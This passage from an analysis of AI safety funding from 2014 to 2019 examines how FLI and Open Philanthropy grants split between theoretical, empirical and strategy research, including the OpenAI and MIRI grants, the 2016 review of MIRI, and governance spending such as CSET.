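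Only Fuxin Li and Kaj Sotala made deep learning the main subject of their proposals, and their grants total $141,642, under 4% of the technical money. GiveWell noticed the shortage at the time and suggested that small grants were a cause. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because so small a grant was not worth a long application. Many of the three-year projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy thought a single graduate student would cost. Budgets of that size suit a researcher working alone on theory better than one who needs a team and a lot of computing power.

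The rejected proposals are confidential, so it is impossible to tell how much the mix of funded projects depended on who applied and how much on the panel's choices. The shortage of deep learning grants reflects the research community's interests in 2015 if few deep learning researchers applied, or the reviewers' judgement if many applied and were rejected.

### What the grantees produced

Grant abstracts describe what researchers plan to do, and those plans often change. FLI's lists of publications offer a partial check on a classification based on abstracts. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counts 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. About half of the papers appeared at established computer science conferences.

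Some of the other publications on FLI's list of 43 were not peer-reviewed. The list includes a working paper, several preprints and technical reports. One of the reports, on machines that improve themselves, is from 2013, two years before the grants.

Several grantees did what they had promised. Evans and two colleagues published a framework for learning the preferences of "ignorant, inconsistent agents". Veloso's group wrote about robots that describe their own journeys in words. Stuart Russell had promised a version of preference learning in which a person and a machine cooperate, and his group presented one at a leading machine learning conference in 2016.

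Other papers fit their grants less well. Under the same value alignment grant, Aijun Bai and Russell found a way for a planning program to look further ahead by grouping similar situations. This makes an agent more capable, and FLI had asked applicants not to focus on capability. The strategy centre's grant supported *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a technical paper by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on how to stop a learning system from factoring human interruptions into its decisions.

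It is also hard to know which papers the grants caused. MIRI received under 4% of the money, and its researchers wrote at least five of the 43 papers, over a tenth. One of these was *Logical Induction*, which gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. But MIRI's technical research cost about $1.84m in 2016, so even if it had spent its whole $250,000 grant that year, other donors would have paid for most of the work.

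Open Philanthropy reviewed the round after a year and a half. Its programme officer Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the round, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. He considered nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the grants. However, eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway. Dewey had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements.

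After the review, Open Philanthropy was also more worried that academics might relabel their existing research as AI safety without changing it. If many did, the round paid for less new safety research than the grant totals suggest. The gap is probably largest for the mixed and empirical projects, since most of them came from university groups with research programmes already under way. MIRI might also have done its theoretical work without FLI's money, but that work was clearly meant as AI safety.

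## Open Philanthropy's technical grants by research type

After the 2015 round, Open Philanthropy's staff suspected that the round's small grants had deterred some leading deep learning groups. In 2016 they made AI risk a major priority and began to choose recipients themselves, usually for grants lasting several years. They often published their reasons and doubts, which are evidence of how one funder thought about the research it supported.

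| Awarded | Recipient | Amount | Term | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2016 | CHAI, UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Mixed |
| Aug 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year | Theoretical |
| Mar 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 3 years | Empirical |
| May 2017 | Stanford (Percy Liang) | $1,337,600 | 4 years | Mixed |
| Jul 2017 | Mila, Montreal | $2,400,000 | 4 years | Empirical |
| Oct 2017 | UC Berkeley (Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan) | $1,450,016 | 4 years | Empirical |
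| Oct 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Theoretical |
| May 2018 | Ought | $525,000 | 1–3 years | Empirical |
| 2018 | AI Fellows (doctoral students) | $1,245,000 | 5 years (assumed) | Mixed |
| Feb 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Theoretical |
| 2019 | AI Fellows (doctoral students) | $2,325,000 | 5 years (assumed) | Mixed |
| Nov 2019 | Ought | $1,000,000 | 2 years | Empirical |
| Nov 2019 | BERI, for its work with CHAI | $705,000 | 2 years | Mixed |
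| Dec 2019 | UC Berkeley (Jacob Steinhardt) | $1,111,000 | 3 years | Mixed |

The amounts come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages and the *Grants Database* of Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy. The amount for the BERI grant comes instead from Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*, a copy of Open Philanthropy's text on a site that collects grant records.

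The table omits FHI, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and other groups that mainly study strategy or policy. That centre's $55m alone slightly exceeds the 14 technical grants combined. The table also omits two earlier grants to BERI for work with CHAI, and five small grants, totalling about $459,000, for training, planning, administration and a prize. The largest of these five was about $159,000 for two students, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)*.

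These grants are classified by the same rules as the FLI grants, but from less information, because Open Philanthropy's pages often describe the researchers in more detail than the research. Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute, counts as empirical because it is a deep learning laboratory. Levine and Dragan count as empirical because they planned to study how robots misbehave when their designers specify the wrong objective. CHAI counts as mixed because its possible topics ranged from inferring people's values from text and video to the properties of an ideal value system. Liang and Steinhardt count as mixed because their grant pages do not describe their methods.

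We count MIRI's grants as theoretical, which may slightly overstate theory's share of the funding. The first grant also covered MIRI's machine learning agenda, and MIRI planned to use part of the second to pay research engineers.

| | Theoretical | Empirical | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 grants | 13% | 65% | 23% | $54.6m |
| Without OpenAI | 28% | 22% | 50% | $24.6m |
| Spread over their terms, to the end of 2019 | 11% | 76% | 13% | $39.6m |
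| Spread over their terms, without OpenAI | 36% | 22% | 42% | $12.1m |

(Rounding makes the first row add up to 101%.)

Without OpenAI, Open Philanthropy's technical grants were split by research type in almost the same proportions as FLI's. But the two funders supported very different theoretical work. All of Open Philanthropy's theoretical money went to MIRI, while FLI gave little to projects close to MIRI's agenda.

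Theory's lead over experiments also depends on how Liang and Steinhardt are classified. Counting them as empirical, which would be reasonable for two machine learning researchers, would put experiments ahead by 32% to 28%.

The last two rows of the table spread each grant evenly over its term, starting the month after the award, and count only the portion before 2020. Liang's grant starts in July 2017, as Open Philanthropy specified. The calculation assumes that the doctoral students' funding lasts five years from September and that Ought's first grant lasts two years. Steinhardt's grant adds nothing because Open Philanthropy awarded it in December 2019.

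With OpenAI excluded, spreading the grants over their terms raises theory's share from 28% to 36%, because MIRI's grants lasted one to three years, while most of the university grants lasted four or five. With OpenAI included, theory's share falls slightly, because nearly all of OpenAI's three-year term came before 2020. When the grants are spread and OpenAI is excluded, theory's share rises from 25% in 2017 to 32% in 2018 and 43% in 2019, while the empirical share rises from 15% to 29% and then falls to 23%. Apart from the OpenAI grant, this funder's money thus shifted slightly toward theory, contrary to the common account that the field moved from theory to experiments in these years.

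### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI received 55% of the money in the table, and including or excluding its grant changes the shares more than any other choice. The grant is classified as empirical because OpenAI's researchers mostly trained and tested neural networks. However, Open Philanthropy (2017) noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on either that work or safety.

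OpenAI, then a non-profit, had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and encourage research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), "to the extent that there is promising work to be done". He would also press for analysis of future policy problems and for high-quality basic research.

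Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but said the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It planned to judge the results by whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how far the two agreed about risk, but it did not set a target for safety research.

Open Philanthropy expected the size of its grant to OpenAI to surprise people and gave several reasons for it. It thought AI risk would matter most if transformative AI, meaning AI that profoundly changes the world, arrived within 20 years, and that a frontier laboratory would then probably have far more influence than an organisation that worked only on risk. It also distrusted its predictions beyond ten years, so it preferred a close relationship that would help it respond to many possible futures to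 a bet on one line of research. Because OpenAI had plenty of other funding, a large grant would not make it dependent on a single funder.

These are arguments for buying influence over a laboratory, and they would have applied about as strongly if OpenAI had worked entirely on theory. The people involved were also unusually close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. They are another reason not to treat the $30m as a measured judgement on the value of experiments, though they don't show that the grant was a mistake.

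Nobody has published how much of the OpenAI grant paid for safety research. If it was a tenth, or $3m, and all of that went to experiments, the 14 grants would be 25% theoretical, 30% empirical and 45% mixed. Experiments would equal theory if only about 5% of the grant, or $1.5m over three years, paid for them. OpenAI's safety team probably cost more than that. The figures without OpenAI are therefore the most useful, though they probably understate experiments a little.

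### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI was the only purely theoretical recipient, and Open Philanthropy examined its research more closely than anyone else had. Open Philanthropy's staff found the work hard to judge from outside, partly because it did not fit neatly into any academic subfield. So they asked MIRI for its five most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and had specialists review them.

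Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty. For example, the trillionth digit of pi is fixed, but someone who has not calculated it might reasonably assign a one-in-ten chance that it is 7. Ordinary probability theory is hard to apply here because it treats anything that follows from known facts as certain, however long the calculation would take. MIRI wanted rules for assigning sensible probabilities in such cases. The fifth result was about reflective reasoning, which concerns how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

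Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written results. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The remaining result, "logical induction", existed only as a presentation that MIRI wanted to keep confidential, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed it without outside help. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their conclusions.

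The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on getting a proof-checking program to reason about itself. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Reviewers disagreed sharply about another paper. Overall, Open Philanthropy compared the output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

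The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. Some thought solutions would help but would be very hard to find. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to be useful if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy did not review MIRI's machine learning agenda, on which MIRI had done very little work by then.

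The review is better evidence about quality than about relevance. The outside academics mainly judged progress, so Open Philanthropy's staff and four advisers, Christiano, Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, judged relevance. The advisers knew the subject well, but they had just publicly backed a different approach by co-writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest and had worked with MIRI, tended to be the most optimistic of the four. Open Philanthropy took this seriously and suggested that his optimism might come from a deeper understanding.

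The choice of papers could also have counted against MIRI. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, because a grant would pay for more people like them, and it wanted to avoid older papers on which Christiano might have collaborated. This was sensible for deciding whether MIRI should expand, but it made the sample less suitable for judging the best agent foundations work.

### A grant of $500,000

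Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5m a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it after the review. Its staff thought they could justify any amount from zero to $1.5m a year, and they chose $500,000 as the amount that best signalled their attitude.

Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a grant, mostly for reasons unrelated to the five papers. It was unsure of its assessment and thought that few other funders would support MIRI if the research turned out to be valuable. It credited MIRI with explaining why it is hard to give a machine the right values, at a time when very few people were thinking about this. It hoped that MIRI would attract researchers who would not otherwise work on safety, and liked having some people in the field who expected standard methods to fail. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for their time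 on the review.

Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. It also worried that only one of MIRI's staff, the recently hired Jessica Taylor, had much practical experience of machine learning. Its intuition was that safety research would work best in close contact with the most advanced machine learning. This intuition is the clearest preference for one kind of research in any of these grant pages.

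MIRI (2016) replied on its blog that the criticisms were generally reasonable, though it thought some of the disagreements needed a longer conversation. Before the review, it had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. It later judged the reviews mostly in line with its low-confidence predictions. This match is of limited help to an outsider judging MIRI's work, since a group with weak research could have made the same forecast.

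MIRI's more substantial objection concerned two of the papers, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. The reviewers had found the results unimportant and unlikely to lead anywhere. MIRI answered that they had led directly to logical induction, which it considered a much more significant result. If the reviewers had missed the papers' importance, MIRI suggested, either it had explained the papers badly or their importance was hard to see from the papers alone.

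### Logical induction and the larger grant

*Logical Induction*, which MIRI published soon after the 2016 grant, describes a hypothetical market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, so its price can serve as a probability. The method sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Such prices have many of the properties that MIRI wanted from probabilities for unproved statements. The paper's main result is a definition and a set of theorems about it, so it is clearly theoretical by the definitions used here.

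Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but it renewed the grant after 14 months, at $3.75m over three years. This was more in total than the $3m it had decided against in 2016, though slightly less per year.

The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy said the reviewer was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning and was rated highly by at least one of its close advisers. It had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, so outsiders cannot check how much weight the opinion deserved.

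After the review, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of agent foundations overall because of its advisers' opinions, but it was more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder willing to accept many failures for an occasional large success can reasonably make a grant on that basis, so the grant is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had come to think theory better than experiments.

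Two other considerations affected the grant's size. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had made few grants for AI risk, and it worried that a large one to MIRI would look like an endorsement. By late 2017 it had made several others, including the one to OpenAI, so this mattered less. It also now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), which described the award as by far the largest contribution MIRI had received, explained that Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to exceed half so that the organisations it supported would stay independent. The amount MIRI received therefore depended partly on MIRI's spending and on what its other donors gave.

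Open Philanthropy used a different method to set the 2019 grant. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, its view of MIRI's strengths and weaknesses was much the same as before, but a committee that dealt with effective altruism organisations chose the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy added to the award that November, and the $2.65m in the table includes the addition. In 2020 it gave MIRI another $7.7m, more than in the previous four years together, so theory would look considerably better funded if the table included that year.

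### Professors and doctoral students

Open Philanthropy made the university grants to attract established researchers to AI safety. It described Liang's grant as one of several it planned for leading AI researchers. It hoped these grants would train younger people, make technical progress and establish safety research as a field. It gave nearly the same reasons for funding Levine and Dragan.

Liang's grant also shows how much larger grants had become. Open Philanthropy gave him more than five times what FLI had given him in 2015, to support his own work and three graduate students at roughly $320,000 to $350,000 a year. It had earlier paid $25,000 so that he could spend time on its investigation, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*.

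The other machine learning grants had a similar form. Open Philanthropy expected Levine and Dragan each to spend about 20% of their time on the project, with help from four graduate students. Mila's grant provided $1.6m for Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal and $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it was excited that one of the world's leading deep learning groups would take up safety. Steinhardt's grant paid for students to work on robustness and on how machines could learn and combine people's preferences, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*.

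CHAI was a larger investment of the same kind. Open Philanthropy thought that a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to enter the field and help establish the subject in mainstream AI. Stuart Russell thought CHAI could spend $1.5m to $2m in its first year and eventually about $7m a year. Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that after two years CHAI would be spending at least $2m a year and have a reasonably good reputation. CHAI probably missed the spending forecast, since it spent about $1.45m in 2018 and reached $2.0m only in 2019.

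Open Philanthropy also funded doctoral students directly through its AI Fellows programme, which received $1.245m for its 2018 class and $2.325m for its 2019 class. Together these grants make up 15% of the money that did not go to OpenAI, more than any recipient except MIRI and CHAI received. They are the hardest grants to classify because the money is tied to a student, whose research may change several times before the degree is finished. Leaving the fellows out would raise theory's share to 33% and the empirical share to 26%.

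### Preferences and missing money

Apart from OpenAI, MIRI received the most money per year from Open Philanthropy. Its 2017 grant was worth $1.25m a year, compared with $1.11m for CHAI, $0.6m for Mila and between $0.33m and $0.37m for each of the other university projects. Taken at face value, these amounts suggest that Open Philanthropy liked theory, but it had criticised MIRI's research more openly than any other recipient's.

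Grant sizes may also reflect the recipients' costs, since MIRI had to pay for its own offices and all its staff, whereas universities already provided offices and employed their professors. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for its grants also concerned people and institutions more than research methods. It wanted influence at OpenAI, respectability and new recruits from the universities, and an unusual point of view from MIRI. It did compare methods in the 2016 review, where it favoured work close to machine learning.

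Open Philanthropy's technical grants leaned much more heavily toward empirical research in 2024 than in 2016–2019. An analysis reproduced on Longterm Wiki found that 68% of $28m in 2024 grants went to evaluations and benchmarks, which are empirical because they test what AI systems can do and how they behave.

The list of earlier grants also omits a good deal of research that others funded. Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5m over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. This money supported his and his students' research, and nobody has separated the safety work from the rest. The list understates theoretical research too, since its grants covered only about a third of MIRI's spending in 2018.

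The gap is probably largest for the companies, since DeepMind and Google Brain paid for their own safety research and do not appear in the table. Open Philanthropy's grants to everyone except OpenAI, spread over their terms, were worth about $3.9m in 2018. Safety spending at company laboratories that year was roughly $3m to $18m. If the true figure was near the top of that range, the companies spent more than four times as much as all these grantees received, and much of it went on experiments.

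## Spending on strategy, forecasting and policy

Counting money for strategy in the field's total spending lowers the shares of both theory and experiments. In 2014 theory received all the technical money but only 54% of the total. In 2016 theory received 39% to 66% of technical spending but 28% to 47% of the total, and experiments received 24% to 43% of the total. Anyone who objects that experiments got only a quarter of the money in 2016 may therefore be objecting partly to the spending on strategy.

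Strategy researchers ask when advanced AI might arrive, who will control it, and what governments, companies and donors should do in the meantime. One of the best-known forecasts comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in 2016 with colleagues from Oxford and Yale. They wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied, about one in five. Most answered a question about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years. The rest answered a question about every occupation instead of every task, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within about 120 years, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The survey used empirical methods, but it counts as strategy because it produced a forecast.

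Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's work on AI governance, published a research agenda on the subject in 2018. Part of it covers technical questions, such as how fast AI might advance and how much computing power that would take. Another covers politics, including the danger that rival countries or companies might neglect safety in a race to build powerful systems. Dafoe also asked what institutions people would choose if they could cooperate. A typical question is whether countries could check that a rival was keeping to an agreement about AI. A good answer might draw on history or game theory, but engineers could not learn from it how to build anything.

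### A falling share

The table that Farquhar compiled for CEA, the Centre for Effective Altruism, lists strategy separately from ethics, outreach and rationality training.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, $ million | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Strategy's share of all spending | 46% | 28% | 23% | 24% |
| All non-technical work, $ million | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.90 | 3.40 |
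| Non-technical share of all spending | 46% | 28% | 29% | 37% |

Strategy's share of spending halved in two years while the money nearly doubled. Most of the fall came in 2015, when technical spending grew by 147% and strategy spending by only 16%. Company salaries account for some of the fall. Excluding companies, strategy's share falls only to 30% in 2016.

Farquhar wrote that strategy spending grew by about 20% in 2016, but the table in the same article implies 61%. Farquhar revised the article in February 2017 after comments from a colleague, so the 20% may be left over from an earlier version. If it is correct, strategy spending was about $1.12m in 2016, or 18% of a slightly smaller total.

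Farquhar concluded that non-technical funding had not kept up with the field. That was true over 2014–2016 as a whole, when total spending grew 3.7 times and non-technical spending 2.4 times, but in 2016 alone both doubled. The forecast for 2017 has non-technical work growing faster than technical work, mainly because of outreach.

Farquhar thought the likely cause was that nobody had a clear idea of how to train people for non-technical work. Someone who wanted to do technical research could take a doctorate in machine learning, but strategy had no equivalent. Farquhar suggested setting up a master's or doctoral course at an existing university, and worried that without more people the field would have little long-run guidance to offer policymakers.

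A reader who commented on the article had the same problem, finding it hard to tell what strategy research was, what skills it needed or which problems were open. The reader wanted a version of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for strategy. The replies recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a paper by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and some lists of questions, but nothing written for newcomers. Dafoe's agenda provided an introduction of that kind the following year.

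There were few strategy jobs. At the end of 2016, the only large employer was FHI, together with SAIRC, the centre it ran with FLI's money. Dafoe's group at Yale was just forming, and Farquhar said that most small groups like it paid low salaries or none.

### New money for governance

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists every grant the funder made at least partly for AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, norms and institutions that affect how AI turns out. Open Philanthropy made 20 such grants from 2015 to 2019 and 17 more in 2020. Only eight of the first 20 went almost entirely to governance, and it made a rough guess at the governance share of each of the others.

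Open Philanthropy estimated that governance made up 35% to 90% of its $30m grant to OpenAI, or $10.5m to $27m. Excluding that amount raises theory's share of Open Philanthropy's 2016–2019 technical grants from 13% to between 16% and 25%, even if OpenAI spent all the rest on experiments. Open Philanthropy does not use the governance percentages in its own budgeting, so they are only informed guesses.

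The early governance grants paid largely for people. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law* (2017), the school received $1,536,222, or about $0.5m a year, to hire two fellows for three years under the law professors Edward Parson and Richard Re.

FHI's 2018 award was much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives the maximum as £13,428,434 over three years, about $17.6m at the time, though it is often misquoted as $13.4m. Much of the money depended on whether FHI could find suitable staff, and the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) reported a firm initial commitment of only £6m. By early 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25m, or $4.1m a year. The misquoted figure implies $4.5m a year, so using it makes little difference to estimates of the field's total spending.

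The award also covered much more than strategy. Its largest parts paid for biosecurity research, Dafoe's governance programme and a training scheme for early-career researchers, and some of it went to technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy guessed that less than 35% supported AI governance, or at most $4.3m of the committed money.

The independent groups had far less. AI Impacts spent about $90,000 in 2018, on two part-time employees, and $316,000 in 2019. GCRI spent $140,000 in 2018 and $250,000 in 2019, although it wanted about $500,000 a year so that its three main staff could work full time. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge spent £789,000 in 2017–18 and £801,000 in 2018–19, but this also covered work on subjects such as climate diplomacy, earthquake debt and animal feed.

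### The $55m think tank

Open Philanthropy gave $55m to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, meant to last five years from January 2019. This was about seven times the total of its technical grants that year. Spread evenly, it comes to $11m a year, nearly 20 times what AI Impacts and GCRI together spent in 2019.

*Georgetown University* (2019) explains why Open Philanthropy funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy expected governments to intervene in AI more often as it advanced, and thought the results would depend on how well officials understood it. It also thought people in national security were often too concerned with having better technology than their rivals, since a country with the best AI could still suffer a serious accident or enter an arms race that made everyone less safe. CSET's director,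 Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and Open Philanthropy thought him unusually alert to such risks. It would have reconsidered its support if he left.

Open Philanthropy also worried that it might be too early to give officials useful advice about advanced AI, and that CSET could do harm by drawing their attention to the subject and prompting premature regulation.

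Much of CSET's early work was about present-day security. In November 2019 it received another $2m, which the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019) describes as support for a two-year programme on AI and cybersecurity. The programme's first topics included the use of AI to attack and defend computer networks. The topic closest to AI safety was the risk of accidents in cyber operations.

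Whether CSET counts as part of the field therefore depends on whether it is classified by its funder's aims or by those of the people doing the work. Open Philanthropy funded it to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and says it will fund useful governance work whether or not the people doing it share that concern. But most of CSET's work falls outside the narrow definition of AI safety, which goes by the aims of the people doing the work, and outside Farquhar's estimates, which exclude near-term AI policy.

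A rough calculation for 2019 shows how much this matters. Technical spending was $13.5m to $33m, plus perhaps $1m at FHI. Strategy spending without CSET was about $4.3m:

- $2.0m at FHI, if half its Open Philanthropy money paid for strategy, a quarter for technical safety and a quarter for biosecurity. This is an assumption, but it roughly fits FHI's output. Of eight FHI papers from 2019 on other subjects than biosecurity, five were about strategy or policy and three were technical.
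- $1.1m at the Effective Altruism Foundation, which by then did little except research on the worst outcomes of AI.
- $0.5m at UCLA and $0.3m at AI Impacts.
- $0.4m at CSER and GCRI, counting only the fraction of their 2019 publications that concerned AI (three of 11 at CSER and one of three at GCRI).

| CSET's spending in 2019 | All strategy, $ million | Technical share of the field |
|---|---|---|
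| Left out | 4.3 | 77–89% |
| $5.5m (half of an even year's share) | 9.8 | 60–78% |
| $11m (an even year's share) | 15.3 | 49–69% |
| $55m (the whole award) | 59.3 | 20–36% |

The last row counts the whole award as one year's spending, which is far too high. The $11m figure is probably too high as well, because a new think tank needs time to hire. But including CSET at $11m lowers the technical share by 20 to 28 percentage points, at least as much as the full uncertainty about the company laboratories' spending could change it.

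If experiments received half the technical money, they would account for 39% to 44% of the field's spending without CSET, and 24% to 34% with CSET included at $11m. When comparing theory with experiments, it is better to leave CSET out, and better still to use shares of technical spending alone.

CSET says it had received more than $100m in total by its third round of funding, in 2021.

### Whether strategy papers were worth paying for

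One reviewer, who read the field's papers every year to advise donors, had once found strategy papers helpful but by 2018 thought fewer had anything new to offer. The reviewer also suspected that people already in the field would write many of these papers without donors' money. These criticisms were of the average strategy paper, and the reviewer exempted papers comparing technical approaches to safety. In 2019 the same reviewer praised Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model of existential risk. In that model, people spend more on safety as they grow richer because extra consumption matters less to them, so faster growth can reduce the total risk by getting humanity through a dangerous period sooner.

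Farquhar thought the field lacked people to write strategy papers, and an award to FHI depended on finding staff. Both are hard to reconcile with the suspicion that such papers would appear anyway. Perhaps many papers appeared but few were good. Another researcher, commenting on a later edition of the review, agreed that most strategy writing was unenlightening but thought this was because the work is extremely difficult. This researcher considered some early papers by Bostrom and Yudkowsky very useful, and so thought the subject was still worth pursuing.

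Open Philanthropy begins its defence of governance work with an example from outside AI. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations paid for a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". The two senators introduced a law that paid for former Soviet states to secure or dismantle their weapons, and by 2013 the programme had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads. One success on that scale could make up for many unhelpful reports, but Open Philanthropy chose this example because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how often such reports succeed.

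The reviewer had a separate objection to lobbying for regulation. It might turn AI researchers against safety, and without their agreement no useful policy was likely to pass. Open Philanthropy shared some of this caution and put numbers on it. Suppose a $1m grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is

0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

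Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that it does equal harm:

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

Open Philanthropy was unsure whether a change would help or do harm more often in governance than in technical research. Stricter rules in the United States and Europe, for instance, might make AI safer, or might let less careful countries take the lead. Open Philanthropy therefore spent some of its money on research into which policies would help.

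That is a good reason to do strategy research before campaigning for particular laws, but it does not show that the papers from these years were good. Open Philanthropy thought a number of governance projects had probably improved the odds of a good outcome, though presumably each only very slightly.

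## MIRI's share of the money and its 2018 nondisclosure policy

The estimates so far have mostly counted MIRI's spending as theory, which is a good approximation for 2014 to 2016. From 2017, however, MIRI put more and more of its effort into writing software, and in November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private. MIRI had the largest budget of any technical safety group outside the companies, so its change of policy makes the whole field harder to classify.

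MIRI's expenses grew more than sixfold in five years, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's expenses, $ million | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.76 | 2.12 | 3.66 | 6.05 |
| Share of technical spending, with companies | 100% | 70% | 38% | 37% | 16–43% | 18–45% |
| Share of technical spending, without companies | 100% | 100% | 58% | 59% | 65% | 67% |

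The shares for 2014–2017 use Farquhar's totals, with MIRI's actual expenses in place of the 2017 forecast. For 2018 and 2019, the total is what MIRI, CHAI and Ought spent together, and the middle row adds the ranges assumed earlier for the company laboratories.

MIRI's own figures agree with the filings to within about 5%. A donor guide written before the end of 2017 put MIRI's spending that year at $1.9m. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) gives a total just below $2.1m.

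The totals are less reliable than the figures for MIRI's expenses. Farquhar's table for CEA counts all of FHI's 2014 work as strategy, although FHI did a little technical research, so MIRI's share that year was slightly under 100%. In the later years, the largest gap in the data is spending by company laboratories, and uncertainty about it is the only reason the 2018 and 2019 figures are ranges.

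In the bottom row, MIRI's share also appears to rise after 2016, probably because the later totals leave out university researchers other than CHAI's. Open Philanthropy's grants to Percy Liang, Mila, Levine and Dragan, and its doctoral fellows came to about $1.7m in 2019 if spread evenly over their terms. Including these grants lowers MIRI's share outside the companies from 67% to 56%, about what it was in 2016.

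These shares are all slightly too high because MIRI did not spend all its money on technical research. Malo Bourgon (2016), later MIRI's chief operating officer, reported that in 2015 MIRI also supported AI Impacts' forecasting work and published a book on clear thinking by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Much of the growth after 2017 came from a boom in cryptocurrency. Donors gave MIRI $5.85m in 2017, more than 2.5 times as much as in 2016, and about 42% of it was in cryptocurrency. An anonymous donor gave $1.01m in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave another $764,970. MIRI received more in 2017 than Farquhar had expected the whole field to spend on technical research. It spent just over a third of the money that year, so MIRI would look almost three times as large in an estimate based on donations as in one based on spending.

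### Agent foundations and the machine learning agenda

In 2015 and 2016 MIRI spent its money mainly on agent foundations. Bourgon's review of 2015 lists 17 papers under its headings for technical research, including some that appeared in 2016. All 17 are proofs, formal models or conceptual arguments. In one, Andrew Critch proved that computer programs with limited resources can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's source code. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other.

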